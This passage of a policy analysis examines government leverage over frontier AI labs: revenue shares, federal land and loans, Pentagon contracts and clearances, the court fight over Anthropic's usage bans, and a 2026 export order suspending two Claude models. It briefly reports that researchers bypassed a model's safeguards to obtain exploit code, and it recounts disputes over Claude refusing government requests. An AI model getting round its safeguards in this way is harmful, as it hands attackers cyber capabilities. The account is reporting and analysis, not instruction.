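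The same problem affects regulation. Suppose a fund that pays dividends to households owns 5% of every large lab, and officials are considering delaying a dangerous model. The delay would lower the fund's value, and voters might notice. In dimensional theory, public ownership makes a company more public, but here it could make the government less willing to use its other powers. It could also have the opposite effect, since voters who own part of an industry may demand more say in how it behaves. Intel's case gives little guidance, because chip factories do not raise the question of whether the product should be released.

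### How much of the labs' revenue comes from government

Anthropic earned less than 1% of its annual revenue from contracts with government agencies, according to its prospectus, as reported by Reuters in Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports revenue of nearly $4.6 billion in 2025. If the percentage refers to that year, agencies paid Anthropic less than $46 million.

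The best-known federal deal with the labs is a Pentagon contract with a ceiling of $200 million, which is the most the agency may spend, not the amount it has paid. Anthropic stated in May 2026 that its annual run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, had passed $47 billion. The contract ceiling is about 0.4% of $47 billion, but this percentage depends heavily on the choice of year.

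| Anthropic revenue | Amount | $200 million as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar year 2025 | $4.6 billion | 4.3% |
| Run rate, May 2026 | $47 billion | 0.4% |
| Third quarter of 2026, multiplied by four | $67.2 billion | 0.3% |

The last row uses the quarterly revenue of $16.8 billion that Mowshowitz reports. A contract that would have been a noticeable share of revenue in 2025 had become a negligible share within a year, though its terms had not changed. Growth in private sales can therefore make a lab look less public on the funding dimension while the government's rights over it stay the same.

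The 0.4% covers only one contract. It excludes Anthropic's sales to other agencies, to the states and to foreign governments, as well as indirect sales. In 2025, 47% of Anthropic's sales, about $2.16 billion, were made through the cloud services of Amazon and Google. A federal agency that uses Anthropic's models this way may have its contract with Amazon, and a private defence contractor may use them for government work without any agency appearing in Anthropic's accounts. Even the prospectus figure of less than 1% could omit such sales.

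These omissions would have to be very large to change the conclusion. If government users accounted for a tenth of Anthropic's sales through cloud providers, which is only a guess, that would add 4.7 percentage points, and the total would still be below 6%.

OpenAI has given no comparable figure. It confidentially submitted a draft prospectus in June 2026, and AllMind found none of its finances in public documents by September. Alphabet does not separately report what Google DeepMind earns from government. There is therefore good evidence that federal money is a small part of Anthropic's revenue, but for OpenAI and Google DeepMind this is only a reasonable expectation.

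The Aerospace Corporation, the Air Force's Cold War missile adviser, is at the other extreme. The Defense Department provided about 96% of its funding in 1994, and Aerospace would have closed without that money, whereas losing its agency contracts would barely affect Anthropic's annual results. The Pentagon has already partly tested this claim about Anthropic. In June 2026, after a dispute over military use, it announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models and would no longer depend on a single provider, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's total revenue continued to grow.

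SpaceX, whose rockets and satellites serve both government and private customers, falls somewhere in between. Mint reports that its share-sale filing described good relations with US agencies as critical to its business. Anthropic's filing instead listed concerns about how government hostility might affect its commercial customers and partners.

### Who finances the labs instead

Anthropic's money comes from investors and customers, and a few companies fill both roles. Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic, sell it computing power, resell its models and compete with it. Reuters estimated that the cloud platforms kept about 16 cents of every dollar customers spent on Anthropic's models through them. The platforms can also see Anthropic's prices, which could affect how they compete with it.

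Anthropic's cash and spending commitments are far larger than any federal contract. Mowshowitz calculates that the company had $131 billion on hand when it filed. In November it sold 956 million new shares at $83 each, raising about $79 billion before fees. TheWrap's *Anthropic Prices Blockbuster IPO at $83 a Share, Defying AI Bubble Fears* reports commitments of roughly $900 billion over the coming decades for chips, data centres and other computing infrastructure, although Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as showing about $800 billion. On either figure, the $200 million ceiling is less than 0.03% of those commitments.

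These suppliers are private, but some have close ties to government. According to AllMind, Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 Nvidia chips, under an agreement that SpaceX can end at 90 days' notice after the first three months. Losing those chips would matter a great deal to Anthropic. Officials could in principle put pressure on Anthropic through a supplier that needs their goodwill, though there is no evidence that they have.

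### Federal land, electricity and computers

Government can also support a lab in kind, which doesn't appear as revenue. An executive order of July 2025, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, directed the Interior, Energy and Defense departments to find federal land for data centres and power plants. The Energy Department chose its sites at Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River. Under a lease, the government still owns the land, while a developer normally pays for the buildings and chips and loses its investment if the project fails.

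The federal government can attach conditions when it leases land to developers. In January 2025 President Biden signed an order that would have required developers on federal sites to supply clean power for their data centres and meet security standards, but President Trump revoked it that July. The land was publicly owned under both presidents, but the political control that came with it was quite different.

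Even a generous programme of this kind would cover only part of what the labs need. Anthropic's commitments are all with private companies, including an announced $50 billion of data centres in Texas and New York with the developer Fluidstack. A lab that disliked the terms of a federal lease could build elsewhere. It would have less bargaining power if private sites had to wait years for a grid connection and federal sites did not, because a short wait is very valuable to a company whose rivals are also waiting.

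The Energy Department owns some of the world's most powerful computers and houses them at national laboratories run by contractors. In November 2025, Trump ordered the department to connect these computers and federal scientific data with AI models in a programme called the Genesis Mission. A month later, the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

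Under the Genesis Mission, the labs mostly support the state. They offer their models to government scientists, while the computers remain public and serve public research. A lab could gain valuable access to data and experts, but it would still need private data centres to train its main products, and the department would decide who used its machines and for what. If one of those computers proved a poor investment, taxpayers would bear most of the cost.

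### Loans and guarantees

A government can lend money directly, or it can guarantee a private bank's loan by promising to repay some or all of the debt if the borrower cannot. In both cases the borrower owns what it builds, and taxpayers carry a risk that would otherwise fall on investors.

Contract income does not measure the benefit a lab gets from a federal loan guarantee or the loss taxpayers could bear. Suppose a lab borrowed $10 billion for a data centre and a federal guarantee lowered its interest rate by one percentage point. The lab would save $100 million a year, but the share of its revenue that comes from government would not change, because no agency would have bought anything from it. If the project failed and the bank recovered only $4 billion, a guarantee of the full amount would cost taxpayers $6 billion.

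No government guarantee for a frontier lab's data centre has been reported. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, raised the idea of a government backstop in November 2025 and backed away from it after strong criticism. Sam Altman then wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres.

Federal credit has reached the industry indirectly. In the same month, the Energy Department lent $1 billion to Constellation, a power company, to help restart a reactor at Three Mile Island whose electricity Microsoft had agreed to buy. Constellation owns the plant, and taxpayers lose money if the company defaults. Microsoft gets power for its data centres without borrowing from the government. Conditions on such a loan bind the power company but might not affect the AI developer that buys the electricity.

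### Export support and the "national champions"

The government offers more to the labs themselves by helping with foreign sales. The American AI Exports Program, which Trump ordered in July 2025, promotes packages of chips, data systems, AI models, security and applications, so that foreign buyers can get everything from American rather than Chinese suppliers.

Companies apply to the American AI Exports Program in groups. Each group has to describe, among other things, its target markets, its business model, the federal help it wants and how its proposal serves American interests (Edwards, 2026, *Commerce Dept Solicits Proposals for AI Exports Program*). The commerce secretary chooses among the proposals after consulting the departments of State, War and Energy and the White House science office. Chosen groups may receive priority in export licence reviews, preferred access to federal credit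 and help from American diplomats, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026).

The department confirmed in *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) that it had received 78 applications. In November it selected 33 groups, led by 19 companies that included Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake. Selection brings access to support but not an export contract, according to the Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*.

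At about the same time, the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration would name more than two dozen American companies as AI "national champions", among them Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI 'national champions'* (Stan, 2026) describes the aim as helping them win business abroad against Chinese competitors. A national champion is usually a company that a government favours because it competes for the nation. Many countries have owned theirs, but this plan would not change who owns the companies. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft* lists the benefits as faster export licences, support for overseas operations and federal financing, which closely match those of the exports programme.

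Who bears the loss depends on the form of support. Mondaq's *U.S. Launches "American AI Exports Program"* lists loans, guarantees, shared financing, equity purchases and political risk insurance. If a foreign customer defaulted on a federal loan for a data centre, taxpayers would lose money. Political risk insurance pays out for events such as a foreign government seizing the building. Diplomatic help costs little and puts no capital at risk. Washington could also buy equity in an overseas project without owning shares in the lab whose models ran there.

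| Public resource | Who owns the asset | Who bears the loss | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leased federal land | Government owns the land, the developer usually owns the data centre | The developer and its lenders | Terms of the lease |
| Energy Department computers | Government | Mostly taxpayers | Approved users and purposes |
| Loan to a power company | The power company | Taxpayers, if it defaults | Terms that bind the power company |
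| Guarantee for a data centre (none reported for a lab) | The borrower | Taxpayers, up to the guaranteed amount | Whatever the government negotiates |
| Support for an export package | The exporter or the foreign buyer | Depends on the form of support | Selection by the commerce secretary, and export rules |

EconoTimes' *Trump Administration Plans to Name Nvidia* (2026) notes that federal rules make the export assistance conditional, so designation does not guarantee a licence or a loan. A company can also refuse to apply. But quicker licence reviews are valuable only because the government requires licences. The Commerce Department can restrict a sale and then reward a cooperative company by deciding its case sooner, so officials can influence a lab's foreign business without spending money on it.

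### Why a lab can need permission more than money

Government paid about 96% of Aerospace's revenue, but it pays under 1% of Anthropic's. The share of Anthropic's revenue that comes from products government could stop it from selling could be many times larger, because a restriction can also apply to sales to private customers. The two shares are unrelated, so a low share of revenue from government is no evidence that government could block only a small share of a lab's sales.

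In June 2026, a federal export restriction led Anthropic to switch off two of its models for all customers for 18 days. If those models had supplied a fifth of its revenue, and customers had bought nothing else from it in the meantime, Anthropic would have lost about 1% of its annual revenue, which is more than all its agency contracts brought in. The actual loss was probably smaller, because Anthropic had released the models only three days before the shutdown and customers could use its older ones.

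Official disapproval can also harm a lab's relationships outside government. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk that spring, a decision that a federal judge ruled unlawful in August. Anthropic warned investors that such measures could harm its reputation with customers, partners and employees whatever the final outcome. Most of them have no contract with the government, but they might still avoid a supplier if they expected it to lose access to a market or feared losing federal work by using it.

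Every business needs some permission to operate, so the relevant difference is how specific that permission is. A corner shop that meets published rules, such as fire regulations, can expect to stay open, and its competitors face the same rules. A lab is in a different position if officials judge its models one at a time and can change their minds after a release.

A lab depends less on government for things it can get elsewhere. Anthropic can replace a federal lease with a site in Texas and a federal loan with money from shareholders, but only the government can grant it an export licence. Its large cash reserves make it less dependent on public money, but they do little to reduce its need for government permission and may increase its losses if that permission is withdrawn. If officials stopped a lab from selling its best model, it would still owe most of its long-term computing bills.

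## What contracts and security clearances let the government decide

Anthropic's agency contracts bring in under 1% of its revenue, but their terms affect who decides how the military may use its models. Contracts and clearances are good evidence of political control because they concern particular decisions. There is more of this evidence about Anthropic than about the other labs, because its dispute with the Pentagon put many of its contract terms into court records. Outsiders know the other labs' agreements mainly from announcements and excerpts.

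### The agreements of 2025 and 2026

In June and July 2025, the Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office made agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The public notice of OpenAI's award describes prototypes for military operations and administration. The department committed just under $2 million of the $200 million when it made the award. The notice lists the award's purpose, value and expected end date, but no clauses on permitted uses or data.

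Anthropic's two-year agreement covered integrating AI across the department, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The government also got the company's models in other ways. Defence and intelligence agencies had used its model, Claude, since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security users, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Those partners agreed to Anthropic's usage policy, so some of the most important terms were outside any direct contract between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

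Anthropic was the first frontier lab to put its models on classified government networks, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. OpenAI announced an agreement for classified networks on 27 February 2026, hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. The excerpts OpenAI published let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes. They bar the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy already requires human control, which is a much weaker limit than a ban by the supplier. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked memo, but he was a competitor who had just lost the Pentagon's business.

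In a public document of 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed Pentagon officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services. This instruction to the department's own buyers indicates what the Pentagon wanted from every lab, but it does not establish what each lab accepted.

### What Anthropic's terms covered

The district court described the arrangement for Claude Gov in unusual detail.

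| Matter | Terms and practice before the dispute |
|---|---|
| Permitted uses | The policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. |
| Model changes | Anthropic could not alter a deployed model. It had to train a replacement, which the department and cloud providers tested before the department approved it. |
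| Monitoring | Software gave prompts a risk score, but it could not intervene and Anthropic could not see the scores. |
| Data | Anthropic could not see the department's prompts. |
| Ending the arrangement | The department could choose another supplier, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it change over. |

The department therefore already controlled most of what happened after delivery. Anthropic's two bans were contract terms that the company had no technical means of enforcing, and it could not directly see whether the department was following them.

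Anthropic had more influence before delivery, because it trained the model and training affects which requests a model refuses. The department could test for refusals, and in this respect it was better equipped than many agencies in the older case studies. But nobody can fully predict a large model's behaviour from tests. Government lawyers conceded that this was equally true of other companies' models.

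An "any lawful use" clause would let the government, rather than the lab, decide which lawful uses to make of a model. Anthropic limits what its other customers may do with Claude, but under the clause it could not set limits for the Pentagon beyond those in law. Officials would first judge what the law allowed, subject to Congress and the courts. The clause would not let them decide which models Anthropic trained, when it released them or who else could buy them.

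Termination terms depend partly on the type of agreement. The government can end an ordinary federal procurement contract for its own convenience. OpenAI's 2025 award was an "other transaction agreement", in which the parties negotiate many of the terms, so the usual clauses do not automatically apply.

### How a company gets a facility clearance

The National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (32 CFR part 117) sets the rules on facility clearances. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) applies them for the Pentagon. A company goes through five main steps.

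1. **Sponsorship.** A company cannot apply on its own account. A government agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor it for work that requires access to classified information.
2. **Eligibility.** The company must be organised under American law, be located in the United States or its territories, and have a record of integrity. It signs a security agreement and discloses its foreign owners, lenders and other foreign ties.
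3. **Cleared managers.** The senior manager, the chair of the board, the facility security officer and the official responsible for insider threats need personal clearances at the same level as the company's. The board can formally exclude other directors and officers from classified information, and they then need no clearance.
4. **Protected premises.** A company that keeps classified material needs approved storage and computer systems. One whose employees see such material only at government sites can hold a clearance without them.
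5. **Reporting.** The company has to report security breaches, suspicious contacts, adverse information about cleared employees, and changes in its ownership or top management. It also has to notify the government when it begins negotiating a sale to a foreign buyer.

A facility clearance gives the government an effective veto over a few senior posts. Shareholders can elect anyone to chair the board, but the company will lose its eligibility for classified work if that person cannot obtain a clearance. The government also learns of a possible foreign takeover before shareholders vote on it. The clearance does not give the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) power over a lab's commercial models or prices.

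DCSA granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The district court noted that Anthropic's limits on military use were in force at the time. The company separately obtained high-level authorisation for its cloud service to handle sensitive but unclassified government data. That authorisation concerns the service's security, and a company can hold it without a facility clearance.

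It is unclear whether OpenAI holds its own facility clearance. OpenAI said that cleared employees would work on its Pentagon agreement, but a personal clearance does not show which company holds the facility clearance behind it. A model's presence on a classified network does not settle the question either, since a cleared contractor may run it. Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, so any clearance for work on its models would presumably belong to an American part of Google.

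### What foreign owners can lose

Foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) can stop a company from getting a clearance even if all its managers qualify. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency looks at who can affect the company's decisions, including through debt, contracts or the right to appoint directors. It then requires a remedy that depends on how much power the foreign party has.

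| Remedy | When DCSA uses it | What the foreign owner loses |
|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The owner has no right to a seat on the board | Access to classified information and influence over classified work. It keeps its votes. |
| Security control agreement | The owner can have a board seat but does not control the company | Its directors cannot take part in classified matters. The board adds at least one cleared American director with no other ties to the company or owner. |
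| Special security agreement | The owner effectively controls the company | Control of the board, because independent American directors must outnumber its own. It keeps a voice in the business, and the company may need special approval for the most sensitive information. |
| Proxy agreement | The owner effectively controls the company | Its votes and its place on the board. Cleared Americans approved by the government vote its shares. |

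Under a proxy agreement, the foreign owner normally keeps its share of the profits and a say in a few fundamental decisions, such as whether to merge the company, sell most of its assets or dissolve it. A voting trust has much the same effect but also transfers legal title to the shares. In either case the owner loses most of its economic authority, but the government does not acquire all of it. The proxy holders are private citizens who run the company independently of both the owner and the government.

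The milder remedies are more relevant to the frontier labs. If Singapore's sovereign wealth fund has no right to appoint a director of Anthropic, its stake would probably require a board resolution at most. DCSA would also have to look beyond shareholdings, because control of Anthropic lies with its founders and a trust. A foreign trustee could therefore matter more than a foreign fund with a large block of non-voting stock. Anthropic's clearance implies that DCSA was satisfied on these points, but it is unclear whether DCSA required a remedy.

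### The argument over "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Amodei gave different reasons for the two bans. He told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, given the consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes it possible to do things that existing law was not written to address. Better models could resolve the first objection but not the second, which is therefore harder to treat as a supplier's warning about its product.

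The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and the law should set the limits on military action. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who negotiated with Amodei, later said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. A commander would have good reason to reject this arrangement during an operation. However, the calls would have concerned only the two banned uses, and the court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought a wider role in operational decisions.

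Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, gives a broader version of the Pentagon's argument. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but thinks a supplier of critical AI cannot also keep control over lawful military uses. His objection is strongest when a supplier changes its terms after the military has come to depend on it. In this case, the bans had been in place throughout, and the department asked for the change.

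On 24 February 2026, Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had not raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which he said could compel Anthropic to provide its services without restrictions.

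Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*, he said the two exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas" rather than operational decisions.

The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then ordered that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. As written, his order would have stopped a company that sold the army boots from using Claude for its payroll.

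### Two designations and two court rulings

On 3 March, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. Two days later, his department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from military systems within 180 days. Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts because Congress had provided different routes for review.

| | Section 3252 of title 10 | Section 4713 of title 41 |
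|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| The risk | Sabotage, maliciously adding an unwanted function, or otherwise subverting a national security system | The same acts, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating an information technology product |
| Court and date | District court in California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
| Decision on the designation | Unlawful | Lawful, by two votes to one |
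| Decision on free speech | The government retaliated against protected speech | The government acted on a refused contract term |
| Decision on due process | Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond first | Prompt notice and a later chance to respond were sufficient |

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government's entire written rationale was a four-page memo by Michael, in which he warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not access, change or shut down a deployed model, and the government did not dispute this evidence. Lin also found that the law gave Hegseth no authority to ban contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated business.

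Officials' other behaviour made Lin doubt that they really feared sabotage. Hegseth's two threats were hard to reconcile because they suggested that Anthropic was both essential to national security and a danger to it. On 4 March, the day after the designations, Michael emailed Amodei about a contract, saying "we are very close here". In April the government was discussing the use of Anthropic's new model, Mythos, and news outlets reported its deployment at the National Security Agency and NASA.

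The D.C. Circuit had already refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that in April the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in wartime procurement.

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority treated the restrictions that Anthropic says it trains into Claude as manipulation of the product's design and operation. The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Claude would fail to do a task the department needed. This reasoning did not require Anthropic to be hostile. According to myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, an Associated Press report, the judges had no reason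 to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but considered them irrelevant.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). Her reading distinguishes more clearly between a supplier that deceives its customer and one that states what its product will not do. The majority's reading has support in the wording, because "any person" is much wider than "an adversary". But every frontier lab trains its models to refuse some requests, so under that reading every lab manipulates its product. The remaining safeguards are the findings the law requires an agency head to make, including that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

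The courts also weighed the same incidents differently. The D.C. Circuit relied on occasions when Claude had refused government users' requests, and on a dispute about its use in an overseas operation. Lin found that one set of refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the ordinary commercial model, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in the overseas operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the designations that the company had no objection.

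Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The D.C. Circuit thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. This is a weaker reason for alarm than Michael's original warning, because the department tests and approves each replacement.

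The D.C. Circuit's majority and Lin disagree about whether Anthropic's speech caused the Pentagon to act against it. The majority, in a passage reprinted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since it was founded, yet the Pentagon gave it the 2025 award, tried to expand the relationship, and acted only when the contract talks failed. Lin noted that the bans had been in force for two years without any complaint about security. She found no mention of a supply-chain risk until the argument became public, and Michael's memo had cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

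Hegseth's ultimatum supports the D.C. Circuit's explanation. He delivered it in a private meeting two days before Amodei's public refusal, and said Anthropic could avoid the designation by accepting a contract term. However, newspapers had already been covering the dispute for weeks. Government lawyers also weakened their case by telling Lin that the department feared secret changes to the model regardless of its contractual rights. If so, accepting the term would not have removed the supposed risk.

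Both decisions on the designations can stand because they concern different laws. The D.C. Circuit's judges said they had "no quarrel" with the conclusions in the California case. For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department, but the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The company argues that the majority turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the request still undecided, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive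 Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. He relied on a small sample of three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings for the executive.

### What refusing cost Anthropic

Some evidence suggests that a frontier lab can give up a government contract. Anthropic kept both bans and its sales continued to grow, while the department needed months to replace Claude.

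The growth in sales is only a partial test of whether Anthropic could prosper under the government's restrictions. Lin suspended the president's and Hegseth's orders on 26 March, within a month, and she gave little weight to growth after that date. The D.C. Circuit left the section 4713 designation in force throughout. Anthropic therefore showed that it could prosper while shut out of the Pentagon's supply chain, but not that it could do so if every defence contractor had to stop buying from it.

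That wider ban could have been very expensive. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. It had a reason to estimate high because it was trying to win the lawsuit, but other evidence also suggests that the measures threatened its revenue. More than 100 business customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which had no part in the military dispute.

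Whether the government punished Anthropic depends on the measure. A buyer that cannot get the terms it wants may reasonably go elsewhere and tell its contractors not to use the rejected product in what they make for it. The surviving exclusion is fairly close to that, although the "risk" label adds a stigma that an ordinary change of supplier would not. A ban on unrelated private business has no such justification. Hegseth was using the department's power over thousands of other companies to make refusal costly, and Lin was right to treat this as more than a purchasing decision.

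Using the Defense Production Act, as he threatened to do, would have gone further by taking away the option to refuse. He did not carry out the threat, so the courts have not ruled on whether the Act could force a lab to remove its usage limits.

For the dimensional approach, the dispute shows that a contract gives the government more influence than its text or value suggests if officials can penalise a company for refusing it. After the two rulings, the lawful penalty appears to be exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain. Anthropic could absorb the lost sales, but a lab that made half its sales to defence contractors for their military work would have found it much harder to refuse the same clause.

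## Government orders and voluntary commitments over model release

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department issued an export-control order requiring a licence before foreign nationals could use Anthropic's two newest models, and within hours nobody could use them. Anthropic could refuse a Pentagon contract and keep selling to everyone else, but it could not refuse this order. The department had this power without owning shares in the company or buying anything from it.

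Most of the government's other measures on model release in 2026 were formally voluntary. Some still gave officials real influence, partly because the labs had just seen what a compulsory order could do.

### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report.

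Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. It ordered the company to suspend access for foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so the company switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

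The two sides disagreed about how serious the problem was. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) summarises the government's account, given by David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated the bypass, that the bypass made a "cyber weapon" usable, and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix Fable or withdraw it. On this account, the government issued the order reluctantly and as a last resort.

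Anthropic replied that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique that revealed minor flaws. The company later tested older and weaker models and found that all of them could write the same exploit code. It had an obvious interest in this result, but the government could have repeated the tests. Anthropic also reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

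Access returned in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos. *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block* (Zimmermann, 2026) quotes Lutnick's finding that "appropriate safeguards are in place". Commerce lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day. Mythos returned first despite having fewer safeguards, which is understandable because the government had approved the organisations that could use it, while anyone could sign up for Fable.

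Before the order ended, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless coding requests. The company promised government testers earlier access to important new models, and offered staff and computing power for government research. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that Commerce dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. The government therefore influenced the product's design as well as its availability. It also obtained computing power from a lab, although the labs might have expected to receive federal support.

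### "Is informed" letters and deemed exports

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a confidential written notice that one company now needs a licence for a particular export. Commerce does not have to propose a rule or invite comments first. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the department has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Those letters concerned specific customers, and wider public rules often followed. The letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national in the world. It was the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

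A deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The law treats it as an export to that person's home country, even though nothing crosses a border. For example, if a company in Texas shows controlled chip designs to a Canadian engineer in its own office, it may need the same licence as if it had sent them to Canada.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets Commerce require a licence if an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

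### Whether answering a prompt releases technology

The order was lawful only if using the models could count as an export. Rozenshtein considers three things the government might have been trying to control: the models' weights, their outputs, and access to the running models.

Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and giving someone a copy of them is the clearest case of releasing technology. But Fable's weights stay on servers, so its users never receive them. A control on weights would have affected some of Anthropic's foreign employees but hardly any of its customers.

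Outputs are a more plausible target. Export rules define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use other controlled items. If Fable explained how to build a controlled cyber tool, that answer might itself be technology, and Anthropic would have released it to the user. But most answers contain no such information, so Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards against the dangerous ones were so weak that only a ban on all foreign use would be safe. The letter does not fit this theory well, because it named the two models rather than any type of output.

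Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* predicts that the government will defend the control on access by pointing to distillation, in which a developer asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. A foreign lab could acquire much of Fable's ability this way without obtaining its weights. Anthropic has accused foreign labs such as DeepSeek of doing this, so it can't easily dismiss the danger.

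The government's best argument is that export law is meant to keep dangerous capabilities from foreign adversaries, and a remote user can now get those capabilities without receiving a file. Mayer Brown criticises much of the order but accepts that the models' reported abilities gave officials factual grounds to worry about foreign military intelligence.

Several legal objections stand in the way:

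- In a 2016 rule, Commerce itself said that merely potential access to technology does not release it, because it does not reveal the technology.
- Commerce advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 treat remote use of cloud software as outside export controls. They were still on the department's website in June.
- Export rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States object code, the form of a program that computers run, as a deemed export, although a skilled person can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Distillation is similarly laborious.
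- The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law does not cover it.

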